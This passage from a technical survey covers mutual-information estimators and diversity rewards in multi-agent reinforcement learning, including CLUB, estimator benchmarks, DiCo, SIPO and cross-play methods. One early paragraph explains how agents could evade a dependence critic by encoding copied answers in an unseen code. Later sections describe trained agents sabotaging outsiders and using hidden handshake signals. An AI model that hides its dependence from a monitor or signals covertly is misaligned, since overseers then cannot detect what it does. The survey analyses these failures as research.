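InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed $\ln 128 = 4.85$. The comparison makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because McAllester and Stratos used the true answer to tune each method's settings. Their own method gains the most, because its models had roughly the right form for the data, and nobody knows the right form for essays.

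### Raising a bound and lowering it

A lower bound on mutual information works well as a reward because a high value is evidence of a real difference between the agents. If the classifier's bound on identity information rises from 0.5 to 1.5 bits on fresh outputs, then, apart from sampling error, those outputs carry at least 1.5 bits about which agent produced them. The agents and the classifier are also trained towards the same objective, which is to raise the bound. However, the difference may still be trivial, such as whether an agent ends its output with a full stop.

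Using the same bound as a penalty is much riskier. The critic's score is the true dependence minus a shortfall, so agents can lower the score either by becoming less dependent or by making their dependence harder for the critic to detect. Suppose agent 2 copies agent 1's answers but writes them in a code that was absent from the critic's training data. The critic's score drops to zero and the penalty disappears, even though agent 2 still depends on agent 1 as much as before. Retraining the critic may expose the code, but the penalty then pushes the agents toward a new one. This is a deduction from the inequality, not a reported experiment.

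A penalty therefore needs an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log p(y\,|\,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[\log p(y\,|\,x)]$$

With the true $p(y\,|\,x)$, CLUB is never below the mutual information, and the two are equal only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. CLUB can be far too high. For example, if two agents each say yes to half the questions and agree on 90% of them, the mutual information between their answers is 0.531 bits, but CLUB gives 1.27 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two yes/no answers.

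The code usually has to replace $p(y\,|\,x)$ with a learned model $q(y\,|\,x)$, and the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues show that it is still an upper bound if the learned model is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. Their derivation also implies that the estimate is too low whenever the model is closer to the shuffled pairs. In the example, a model that puts the agreement at 60% instead of 90% gives 0.234 bits, less than half the true value. The estimate drops below the true value once the model puts the agreement under about 71.5%, and it is zero for a model that has learned nothing.

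Cheng and colleagues prove that any such underestimate is no larger than the model's error, $D_{KL}(p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,q(y\,|\,x))$. This error should be small when the data are fixed and the model has trained well on them. During reinforcement learning, however, the agents keep changing, and the penalty favors changes that the model hasn't yet learned, so the error may not stay small.

Access to the agents' probabilities gives a safer upper bound on identity information. For any fixed reference $Q$,

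$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k D_{KL}(P_k\,\|\,Q) = I(K;X) + D_{KL}(M\,\|\,Q)$$

where $M$ is the mixture of the agents. Their average divergence from a shared reference is thus never less than their identity information. GRPO's usual penalty therefore works against an identity reward. If it holds the agents to an average of 0.1 bits from one reference, their identity information can't exceed 0.1 bits.

### What recent benchmarks find

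Nearest-neighbour estimators need no training. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sampled pair, it finds the distance to the $k$-th closest pair and counts how many other samples lie within that distance in $x$ alone and in $y$ alone. If many samples are close in one variable but not in both, the dependence is weak.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics and generative models on data with known mutual information, and found that none was best in every case. The nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the critics and took much less computation on variables with few dimensions, but they didn't finish within the time limit on pairs of raw 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

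All the critics except InfoNCE finished, but their errors were large. When the brightness of the two images shared 5 nats, MINE was off by 2.30 nats, NWJ by 3.49, and a generative method based on diffusion models by 0.93. Compression made the problem much easier. Foresti and colleagues tested pairs of photographs that shared only their class, one of ten. When they first reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG and the critics came within 0.03 nats of the true value at every level of mutual information tested, up to 2.3 nats. The critics failed completely on the uncompressed photographs.

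More samples helped only up to a point. For single-number variables, one InfoNCE critic's average error fell from 3.07 nats with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000. Accuracy also depended on how the variables were distributed. The diffusion method recovered about 100 of 128 nats when each variable followed a bell curve, but only about 50 when Foresti and colleagues relabelled the same values to be spread evenly. Relabelling doesn't change the true mutual information, so a reward based on this estimator could change when agents make the same choices but express them differently.

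The number of dimensions in the data may matter less than the number that carry the dependence. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits. Their procedure recovered the shared information from 256 samples when it lay in 10 underlying dimensions, but about 100,000 samples weren't enough when it was spread over 100 or 500. Estimating the dependence between replies could therefore be feasible if they share a single choice between two methods, but probably isn't if they share hundreds of faint habits of style.

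The same experiments show that an estimator can also overestimate mutual information. A critic that trains repeatedly on the same samples starts to memorise them, and its estimate on those samples keeps rising past the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop training when the estimate on separate test data peaks. They also repeat the calculation on smaller subsets and report failure if the results don't follow a simple trend. With 8 bits of shared information and plenty of samples, a MINE variant called SMILE still gave estimates far above 8, while InfoNCE stayed near its 7-bit ceiling.

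A network can also learn to estimate mutual information from examples. Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained one on 625,000 artificial datasets whose mutual information was known. On types of distribution not included in its training, with 300 to 500 samples, its mean squared error was 8.8, compared with 43 for KSG, 50 for InfoNCE and about 33,000 for MINE. Its estimates were still typically off by about 3 nats, on datasets with up to 40 nats of mutual information. MIST also did poorly on consistency checks, including one based on the data processing inequality. Gritsai and colleagues caution that it may need more work before it can serve as a general training objective, and that the reliability of all such estimators during optimisation is an open problem.

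The benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed data, but agents' outputs change during training. If an estimator overestimates by the same amount for every output, the agents' incentives don't change. If it overestimates only for certain kinds of output, agents get more reward for producing those.

### Few agents or long texts

Estimating identity information among a few agents avoids most of these problems. For eight agents it is at most 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, far below the $\ln N$ ceiling for any realistic sample. The classifier only has to choose among eight labels, and the designer already knows the labels' entropy, so only the classifier's average log-loss has to be estimated. McAllester and Stratos show that the error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the loss is bounded. If the classifier always gives every agent at least a 1% probability, then by their formula the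 error from 10,000 fresh outputs is at most 0.09 bits, with 95% confidence.

The dependence between long texts can be much larger. Using the difference of losses, McAllester and Stratos estimated about 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, the estimates were around −2.5 bits, close to the correct value of zero. A critic would need around $10^{36}$ samples to certify 120 bits. Much of the information shared by two replies to the same question is likely to come from their common subject, so penalizing all of it would discourage agents from staying on topic.

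Designers can make estimation manageable by extracting a short answer from each reply and counting how often each combination of answers occurs, as with the yes/no questions. But the data processing inequality implies that the mutual information between the extracted answers is only a lower bound on the mutual information between the full replies. If agents are penalised only on the extracted answers, they could make those answers independent while still copying each other's reasoning.

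## Game-playing teams rewarded for being distinguishable

Most game-playing teams in research are small, so identity information is easy to estimate. The consensus here means the average of what the teammates would do in the same situation.

Rewarding teammates for being recognisable builds on earlier single-agent work in unsupervised skill discovery. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) rewarded a simulated robot when a classifier could guess its skill from the states it visited. They classified states rather than actions because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. They also added an entropy bonus to make each skill as random as possible while keeping it recognisable. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but not to walk in a straight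 line.

### Why teammates on one network act alike

Teammates often share one network because each player's experience then trains all of them. But Li and colleagues point out that a shared network tends to choose similar actions for similar observations. Football players near the ball see almost the same thing, so they all compete for it. Adding the player's number to the network's input, as the rival methods in their experiments did, makes separate roles possible but doesn't give the players any reason to take them up. Fully separate networks allow roles too, but then every player has to learn to dribble and shoot from scratch.

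Li and colleagues compromised. Their agents choose actions with a Q-function, a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Player $i$'s estimate is the sum of a shared part and a private part:

$$Q_i(a\,|\,\tau_i) = Q^S(a\,|\,\tau_i) + Q_i^I(a\,|\,\tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is everything the player has observed and done so far. A penalty on the absolute size of the private part keeps it close to zero unless being different helps.

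They illustrated this with a small maze game. Four agents start in a central room and eat dots in four outer rooms, reached by corridors of different lengths. After training, each agent went to a different room. The private components had the most influence in the central room and the corridors, where the agents had to split up. The shared component dominated in the outer rooms, where every agent needed to find dots.

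### The action reward and the observation reward

The objective is the mutual information between an agent's identity $K$ and its whole trajectory $\tau$. A trajectory alternates between actions and observations, so the log-ratio splits into a sum over time steps:

$$I(\tau;K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p(a_t\,|\,\tau_t,K)}{p(a_t\,|\,\tau_t)} + \sum_t \log\frac{p(o_{t+1}\,|\,\tau_t,a_t,K)}{p(o_{t+1}\,|\,\tau_t,a_t)}\right]$$

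plus a term for the first observation, which the agents can't influence. The action sum is large if knowing the player helps to predict what it does next. The observation sum is large if knowing the player helps to predict what it sees next, even when the history and the action are already known.

For the action part, Li and colleagues obtain $p(a_t\,|\,\tau_t,K)$ by converting all of a player's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions more probability. They don't use the policy itself because these agents almost always take the action with the highest Q-value, so two players with the same top-ranked action would look identical however much their other Q-values differed. The reward is the KL divergence of the softmax probabilities from the team's average, the same calculation as for the two yes/no agents.

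For the observation part, two networks predict the next observation, one with the agent's identity as an input and one without. The reward is how much the identity improves the prediction, measured in log-probability. The code averages both parts over the agents, weights them, and adds the result to the team's reward from the game.

### Football and StarCraft

The football experiments used three attacking scenarios in Google Research Football, a simulator in which each player chooses among 19 actions. The team received a reward only at the end, +100 for winning and −1 otherwise, so it had to find a complete scoring move before it could learn from the reward. Li and colleagues trained each method five times, with a different random seed each time. Their method outperformed the four other methods in all three scenarios. In one learned attack, a player drew the defenders and the goalkeeper towards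 itself, the ball crossed the penalty area, and a teammate shot.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each agent controlled one unit in a battle. The method did better than its rivals on the four maps that the benchmark rates "super hard" and about the same on two "hard" maps. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard maps call for uniform behaviour. On one super-hard map, six friendly units face 24 enemies and lose if they attack together. The trained team divided the labour by sending one unit away to draw off most of the enemies. That unit died, but the others used the time to destroy a small group of enemies, and then another unit did the same as the first.

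The ablations, in which Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, make it harder to credit the mutual information reward alone:

| Component removed | Football counterattack | StarCraft, 6 against 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Action part of the reward | Smallest loss among the reward ablations | Smallest loss |
| Penalty on private networks | Fell to about the level of MAVEN, a rival method | Among the worst, about level with QPLEX, another rival |
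| Private networks (identity as an input instead) | Worse than QPLEX | Acceptable |

Removing the whole reward also noticeably hurt the football team, so both the reward and the private networks mattered there. The reward barely helped a fully shared network. Without the penalty that limits private behaviour, the players became too different to cooperate well.

Another ablation rewarded the team for producing varied trajectories overall, but no longer for making each player's trajectory predictable from its identity. On the StarCraft map, the team performed as badly as it did without the penalty, so the players needed to differ consistently from one another, not just behave in varied ways.

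The method also needed tuning. The weight on the diversity reward ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 across the StarCraft maps, and it was lowest on one of the two maps where the method had no advantage.

### When a small difference is enough

The reward reaches its maximum of $\log n$ for $n$ agents once a classifier can identify every agent with certainty, as *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains for skills. Three footballers can receive at most 1.10 nats. They would receive the full amount if they responded to the same situation by pushing with forces of 0, 1 and 2 units, or with forces of 0, 0.001 and 0.002.

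Eysenbach and colleagues saw this problem and hoped that the entropy bonus would push skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly needs plenty of room to avoid states that the classifier associates with another skill. Later methods of this kind could still produce skills that differed only slightly, as with the pushing robot that only moved its gripper.

In the exact formula, a player whose history has already revealed its identity earns nothing more, so the total over a match can't exceed $\log n$. Li and colleagues' code can exceed this cap because it computes the team's average as if every player were equally likely to have produced the history. Three players who would always choose different actions then earn 1.10 nats at every step, or 110 nats over 100 steps. On one StarCraft map, this approximation did better than a learned estimate of who had produced the history. Li and colleagues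 suspect that errors in the learned estimate made training unstable. The continuing reward could also explain the result, but they didn't test this. Players still receive the same reward for a tiny difference between actions as for a large one.

The action part is also easier to exploit, since an idle player far from the ball can earn it by moving pointlessly. That may be why removing it did the least damage.

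### Rewarding distance between states

Fu and colleagues, whose grid and idle-footballer examples appeared earlier, built State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), which rewards distance between the states that policies reach. It seeks several different strategies for a whole team rather than different roles within one team. SIPO trains the strategies one after another, and each must stay at least a chosen distance from all earlier ones. The code raises the weight on the diversity reward while a strategy is too close to an earlier one and lowers it once the strategy is far enough away, so the team can then concentrate on winning.

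They tried two ways of measuring distance. One compares each state $s$ with states $s'$ that an earlier strategy visited, and subtracts the average of $\exp(-\|s-s'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. This penalty is close to 1 when the states nearly coincide and fades as they move apart. Like mutual information, this measure of distance stops growing, but the designer chooses $\sigma$, which sets how far apart states must be to count as different.

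The other trains a network $f$ to give high scores to the new strategy's states and low scores to the old one's, under a Lipschitz constraint, which means the scores of two states can't differ by more than the distance between them. States 0.01 apart can therefore differ in score by at most 0.01, whereas an unconstrained network could separate them as sharply as a classifier does. The largest achievable difference between the two strategies' average scores is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you would have to move one distribution's probability to turn it into the other. SIPO's code enforces the constraint only roughly, by keeping the network's weights small. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* applies the same kind of constraint to a single robot's skills.

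Fu and colleagues trained four strategies with each method in three football scenarios and counted how many used different passing routes. The averages below come from three seeds:

| Method | Three attackers against one defender | Counterattack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, Wasserstein distance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SIPO, exponential penalty | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| RSPO, which compares actions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
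| SMERL, a variant of Diversity is All You Need | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| No diversity reward, new seed each time | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Training from four different seeds with no diversity reward found more strategies in every scenario than training with SMERL's mutual information reward. SMERL's policies also barely differed in a test with a simulated humanoid, where the average difference in joint forces between them was 0.01, compared with 0.71 for the Wasserstein version of SIPO. These methods differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mutual information. A cleaner test replaced only SIPO's distance reward with one based on actions, which reduced the number of strategies found from 3.0 in each scenario to 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7.

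The results also depend on how SIPO applies the reward. With a fixed weight instead of an adjustable one, it found a single strategy in the easiest scenario and didn't converge in the other two. Training the strategies in sequence helped in a separate navigation task with four landmarks, reaching an average of 3.5 landmarks, compared with 2.0 when all the policies trained together. Sequential training takes longer, though, because each strategy has to finish training before the next one starts. SIPO also needs a description of the game in which distances are meaningful, such as the positions of players and the ball. If the input were raw images, another network would first have to extract such a description.

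### Holding diversity at a set value

Designers who reward distance must still decide how much weight to give that reward relative to winning. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) object to diversity rewards in general because they change the objective, need retuning for each task, and leave the designer unable to predict how diverse the team will become. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), fixes the team's diversity at a chosen value and trains the agents on the task reward alone.

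They measure diversity with a quantity that *System Neural Diversity* (2023) introduced. It takes the Wasserstein distance between two agents' actions in the same situation, and averages it over all pairs of the $n$ agents and a set $O$ of observations:

$$SND = \frac{2}{n(n-1)|O|}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

If each agent always takes one fixed action, $W_2$ is the distance between the actions. The players who push with forces of 0, 1 and 2 have pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2, so their diversity is 1.33. With forces of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the diversity is 0.00133, although identity information is the same in both cases.

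To hold this number fixed, DiCo writes each policy as a shared part plus an individual deviation, and rescales the deviations:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{SND_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{SND}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

Here $SND_{\text{des}}$ is the chosen value and $\widehat{SND}$ is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. If the deviations have a diversity of 0.3 and the designer wants 0.6, the code doubles them. The shared part cancels when you subtract one agent's action from another's, so doubling the deviations doubles every distance. This works for continuous actions such as forces, but it doesn't apply directly to a choice among words, because you can't double the difference between two words.

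Bettini and colleagues' clearest experiment is a game of tag in which two agents chase a third. Without a constraint, the chasers' diversity settled at about 0.3 and both ran straight at the target. Fixing diversity at 0.3 gave the same reward, which suggests that the rescaling neither helped nor hurt. Fixing it at 0.6 almost doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to trap the target between them and cut off its escape. In another task, four agents had to collect four pieces of food. Identical agents went after one piece at a time as a group, and two unconstrained agents sometimes went to the same piece. Agents whose diversity was fixed at a high value learned the best assignment of agents to food.

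Too much diversity can hurt a team's performance. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained simulated soccer teams against hand-written opponents. With two players a side and no kicking, fixing diversity at 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 was too low and 0.5 too high. Unconstrained teams became too diverse to benefit from shared skills. With five players a side and kicking, unconstrained teams failed to learn the game. Teams with controlled diversity did best, and one of their players became a goalkeeper.

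Without kicking, the five-a-side teams with controlled diversity scored close to 1 on average, where 1 means scoring in every match and −1 means conceding in every match. Teams of identical players averaged 0.75. The best team of each kind scored close to 1, so identical players could beat these opponents but learned to do so less reliably. When those two teams played each other 10,000 times, the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches and drew or lost the rest. This compares only one trained team of each kind, and the averages come from three training runs.

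DiCo's main limitation is that somebody has to choose the diversity value. Bettini and colleagues suggest trying several values, or setting a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value. Trying several takes more training runs, and reporting the best one somewhat favors DiCo in a comparison with a single unconstrained setting.

A single average also doesn't show how diversity is distributed across the team. Four identical players and a goalkeeper at distance 1 from each of them have a diversity of 0.4, and so do five players who are all 0.4 apart. Because the measure compares actions, an idle player's pointless movements count towards it. A team could even meet the target by requesting different forces beyond the permitted range, if the simulator cuts them all back to the same maximum. Bettini and colleagues add a way to discourage this. At least in a navigation task with two agents and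 two goals, the agents used their diversity sensibly, differing most between the goals, where they had to go in opposite directions, and little where both goals lay in the same direction.

### What work of 2026 adds

System Neural Diversity compares every pair of agents, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the team's size. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) shows that a random sample of about 10% of the pairs is enough. For 50 agents, the sample has about 120 pairs instead of 1,225, and measuring diversity takes a little over a tenth of the time. With sampling, DiCo still kept the team's diversity within 1% of the set value, and across nine matched pairs of training runs the average difference in reward was indistinguishable from zero. Sampling makes the method practical for larger teams, but choosing the set value is no easier.

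Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep mutual information but replace the agent's identity with a description of behaviour that the designer chooses. In their experiments, two agents share control of a simulated robot's joints, and the description is the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground. The code picks a target description and rewards actions for their estimated mutual information with it. It also keeps an archive of the best team found for each combination of fractions, so a twitch that doesn't change these fractions can't fill a new place in the archive. Removing the reward left more of the archive empty for both robots used in this test.

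Their derivation of the reward is weaker than this result. It measures the information that a state and action carry about the target when that same state and action are already known, which is zero by definition. The agents actually receive the score of a MINE critic, so the reward is better understood as a learned measure of how well an action fits the target gait. Chen and colleagues also list methods from 2023 and 2025 that still reward mutual information with an agent's identity or role, including one that links an agent's current role to its expected future trajectory.

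## Cooperative agents trained to be incompatible with each other

The football players in the previous section always played with the teammates they had trained with. Cooperating with strangers, such as people, is a harder problem, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork. Cooperative agents usually train by self-play, where an agent practises with a copy of itself or with one fixed partner, and the pair settles on an arbitrary convention. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a cooking game in which an agent that has learned to expect onions from its right may not react properly when a human brings them from the left.

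An agent that has practised with partners following many conventions should cope better with unfamiliar partners. Repeating self-play with new random seeds may produce the same convention each time, so researchers train a population of partners and reward each one for differing from the strategies that the rest of the population already follows.

### From different routes to incompatible strategies

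Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), a method from 2021, rewards the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of trajectories that different partners produce. This is a form of identity information, so it can reward trivial differences as much as important ones. Sarkar and colleagues describe two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but walk round the kitchen by different routes. Both teams do just as well if they swap cooks, yet measures of this kind count the two conventions as entirely different.

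Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. A best response to a partner is a policy that earns the highest possible reward alongside that partner. Two partners differ only superficially if the best response to one does equally well with the other, within a small margin. An agent learns nothing extra from practising with both, and the second partner takes a place in the population that a different strategy could have filled.

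Their alternative, Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), measures difference by the score in the game. Each of $K$ teammates trains alongside its own best-response partner. The code records $C_{ij}$, the score when teammate $i$ plays with the partner trained for teammate $j$. The entries with $i=j$ are self-play scores, and the others are cross-play scores, from pairs that didn't train together. Collecting the terms of their formula gives

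$$\text{BRDiv} = (2K-1)\sum_i C_{ii} - 2\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}$$

so the population does best when every pair succeeds together and fails with outsiders.

In one of their test games, two agents on a five-by-five grid earn a reward by meeting in a corner. Two corners are worth 1 and the other two 0.75. If two teammates go to the same 1-point corner, all four scores are 1 and BRDiv is $3 \times 2 - 2 \times 2 = 2$, whether or not they take different routes. If one of them and its partner switch to a 0.75-point corner, the cross-play scores drop to zero and BRDiv rises to $3 \times 1.75 = 5.25$.

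In this game and in one about collecting objects, agents that practised with BRDiv's teammates generally did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than agents that practised with TrajeDi's. Rahman and colleagues tried five settings of TrajeDi, and none reliably removed superficial differences. But in a cooking game, BRDiv did worse than the other methods with hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the job. BRDiv's population contained only competent teammates, so the agent had no practice with bad ones.

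Sarkar and colleagues isolate the difference between the measures with a game in which two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. Of the 64 possible combinations, 16 earn one prize and one earns a different prize. Two agents trained with a reward for different action probabilities almost always both learned to win the first prize, because there are many ways to win it. When Sarkar and colleagues instead subtracted the cross-play score, the second agent gained nothing from winning the first prize in any way, and it consistently learned the other combination.

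### Sabotage and handshakes

Methods that minimise cross-play differ in detail, but for a population of $m$ policies the objective is typically

$$\sum_{i}\Big(U(\pi_i,\pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} U(\pi_i,\pi_j)\Big)$$

where $U(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the expected score when policies $i$ and $j$ play together and $\lambda$ is the weight on cross-play. A pair can score badly because its strategies clash or because one player ruins the game on purpose, and the formula rewards both equally. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call the deliberate version self-sabotage, meaning behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game.

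In the card game Hanabi, where players build shared sequences of cards, agents learned to end games early by playing cards they knew were unplayable. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

To sabotage outsiders without ruining its self-play score, an agent has to recognise the partner it trained with. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal for this a handshake. In their example, one cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. The partner it trained with picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. An outsider keeps fetching onions instead, so the first cook sees that the plate hasn't moved and sabotages the game. The handshake takes little time and the sabotage never happens in self-play, so the self-play score hardly changes. Two pairs can therefore appear completely incompatible while cooking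 in the same way. The plate identifies an agent through a small change in behaviour, like a full stop that marks which agent wrote a text, but here the agents use that information to decide whether to cooperate.

### Hiding whether the partner is an outsider

Early fixes tried to prevent agents from working out whether they were in self-play or cross-play. ADVERSITY, a 2023 method for Hanabi, relies on players not being able to see their own cards. As Sarkar and colleagues explain it, the method takes what an agent has observed in a cross-play game and constructs a hidden state that would have produced the same observations in self-play. Each observation is then equally likely to come from either kind of game, so the agent can't tell when to sabotage. This worked very well in Hanabi. In Overcooked, some situations arise only in cross-play, and players can see everything, so there is no hidden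 state to reinterpret.

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, adds practice games that switch from one kind of play to the other, which they call mixed-play. The code picks a random moment in each practice game. Until then, every move comes at random from either the new convention or an earlier one. From then on, both players follow the new convention and earn the normal reward, and training uses only these later moves. An agent whose partner has ignored the handshake may therefore still be about to enter self-play, where sabotage would lower its own reward. The new convention $\pi_n$ maximises

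$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention most compatible with the new one, and $J_M$ is the score in the later part of mixed-play.

A test of the weight $\beta$ used a game in which two players stand on a line of five places. On each of two turns, both must move one or two places. They score a point each time they land on the same place, so the best possible score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty.

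| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, players sometimes jumped off the line on purpose, and the pair lost points in self-play. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed both problems. At a weight of 1, the new convention copied the old one in about a quarter of games.

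The better test is whether training with these partners helps an agent cooperate with people. Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on eight CoMeDi conventions and had 25 people play Overcooked with it in a ring-shaped kitchen. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained on conventions made without mixed-play, 2.24 for one trained on statistically diverse conventions, and 2.08 for ordinary self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25, but with a separate group of only eight people. Most players were closest to CoMeDi's first convention, which comes from ordinary self-play, but none followed a single convention throughout.

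Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play works only if repeating a handshake reduces the agents' reward. If agents can signal without penalty at every moment, they can check each other's identity again after the switch and continue to sabotage outsiders. They suggest removing such signals from the game or penalizing their use.

### Sabotage without a signal

Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity can't solve the problem in general. Their counterexample is a game with one simultaneous move, in which player X chooses a row, player Y chooses a column, and both receive the number shown, as Lauffer and colleagues set it out:

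| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

There are two sensible conventions, A with C and B with F. Each scores 1 in self-play, and mixing them scores 0. But the first pair can switch to A with D, and the second to B with E. Self-play then falls only to 0.9, while both cross-play scores fall to −1. With the weight of $\lambda = 0.25$ that Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments, each pair's objective rises from 1 to $0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15$. The switch raises the objective for any weight above 0.1.

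D is worse than C whatever X does, and E is worse than F, so a player who cared only about the score would choose neither. Yet the players can use D and E without a handshake. They see nothing before they move, so ADVERSITY has no observation to reinterpret and CoMeDi has no earlier move to mix. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that both methods end up with the two sabotaging pairs.

That conclusion needs a small correction for CoMeDi, which trains its first convention by ordinary self-play and so would start with a sensible pair such as A with C. The second pair still has a reason to sabotage. Choosing E instead of F lowers its self-play score by 0.1 and lowers the average cross-play score from 0 to −0.5. Sarkar and colleagues suggest weights of 0.5 on cross-play and 1 on mixed-play as reasonable settings. With those weights, the lower cross-play score adds 0.25 to the second pair's objective,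 which outweighs the loss of 0.2 that results if mixed-play counts the self-play loss a second time.

### Best responses and manipulators

Instead of hiding information from the agents, Lauffer and colleagues restrict which policies they may learn. In rationality-preserving policy optimisation, agent $i$ may pursue any added objective $O_i$, as long as its policy is a best response to at least one possible partner:

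$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \in BR(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}$$

In the matrix game, this rules out D. If X plays A with probability $p$, then C earns $p$ on average and D earns $0.9p - (1-p)$. C therefore earns $1 - 0.9p$ more than D, which is always positive. E is ruled out for the same reason, so only the sensible conventions remain.

Checking the condition directly would require searching through every possible partner. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, instead gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent is never rewarded for diversity and is trained mostly to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator is rewarded for diversity, which it can affect only by changing what the agent learns. For example, it can play A to make player Y choose C, but nothing it does can make D the best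 reply.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The code copies the agents and trains the copies briefly with their manipulators.
2. It pairs the updated copies with one another and measures their self-play and cross-play scores.
3. It works out how a small change in each manipulator's behaviour would have altered those scores, by calculating derivatives through the copies' learning, and adjusts the manipulators accordingly.
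4. It trains the real agents for one step with their manipulators.

After training, the designers discard the manipulators and keep the agents.

A manipulator could still exploit its objective by keeping its agent so unfamiliar with other partners that the agent plays badly with them. To prevent this, each agent also plays training games with the others in the population, and the code gives these games a small weight, usually between 0.05 and 0.2. Lauffer and colleagues found that smaller weights in this range produced more diverse strategies, while larger ones produced more adaptable agents. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

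This extra practice directly rewards agents for cooperating with outsiders, so it is harder to credit the constraint alone. The matrix games give clearer evidence, because Lauffer and colleagues set the weight to zero there and the agents still chose the sensible conventions.

### Results in coin collecting and Overcooked

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in matrix games, Overcooked, simplified versions of Hanabi and a coin-collecting game called STORM. In STORM, two agents gather red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet and the game draws coins of the same colour from their collections. When trained with manipulators, one agent learned to prefer red and the other green. When paired, each first took a coin of its own colour, then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching one for a partial reward. CoMeDi's cross-play score there fell to zero. When the researchers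 added a square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, CoMeDi's agents went there deliberately in cross-play, while the agents trained with manipulators avoided it.

In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, the scores were:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play minimisation alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimisation with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

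The low cross-play scores came from agents blocking the plate dispenser. The method with manipulators failed completely by the usual measure of diversity, because its agents were fully compatible. Lauffer and colleagues take this as evidence that the kitchen offers very little genuine diversity. But their own search for weaknesses in the same kitchen found a rational partner that cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise when the agent expected clockwise movement. Incompatible strategies therefore exist there, and the agents more likely scored 240 because they learned to adapt to each other.

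CoMeDi's poor result here is compatible with Sarkar and colleagues' study, in which an agent trained on CoMeDi conventions also did best with people in this kitchen, because the two results measure different things. That agent learned by copying self-play under those conventions, so it could have picked up a handshake but wouldn't have seen any sabotage of outsiders. A population whose members sabotage each other can still provide useful examples of cooperation.

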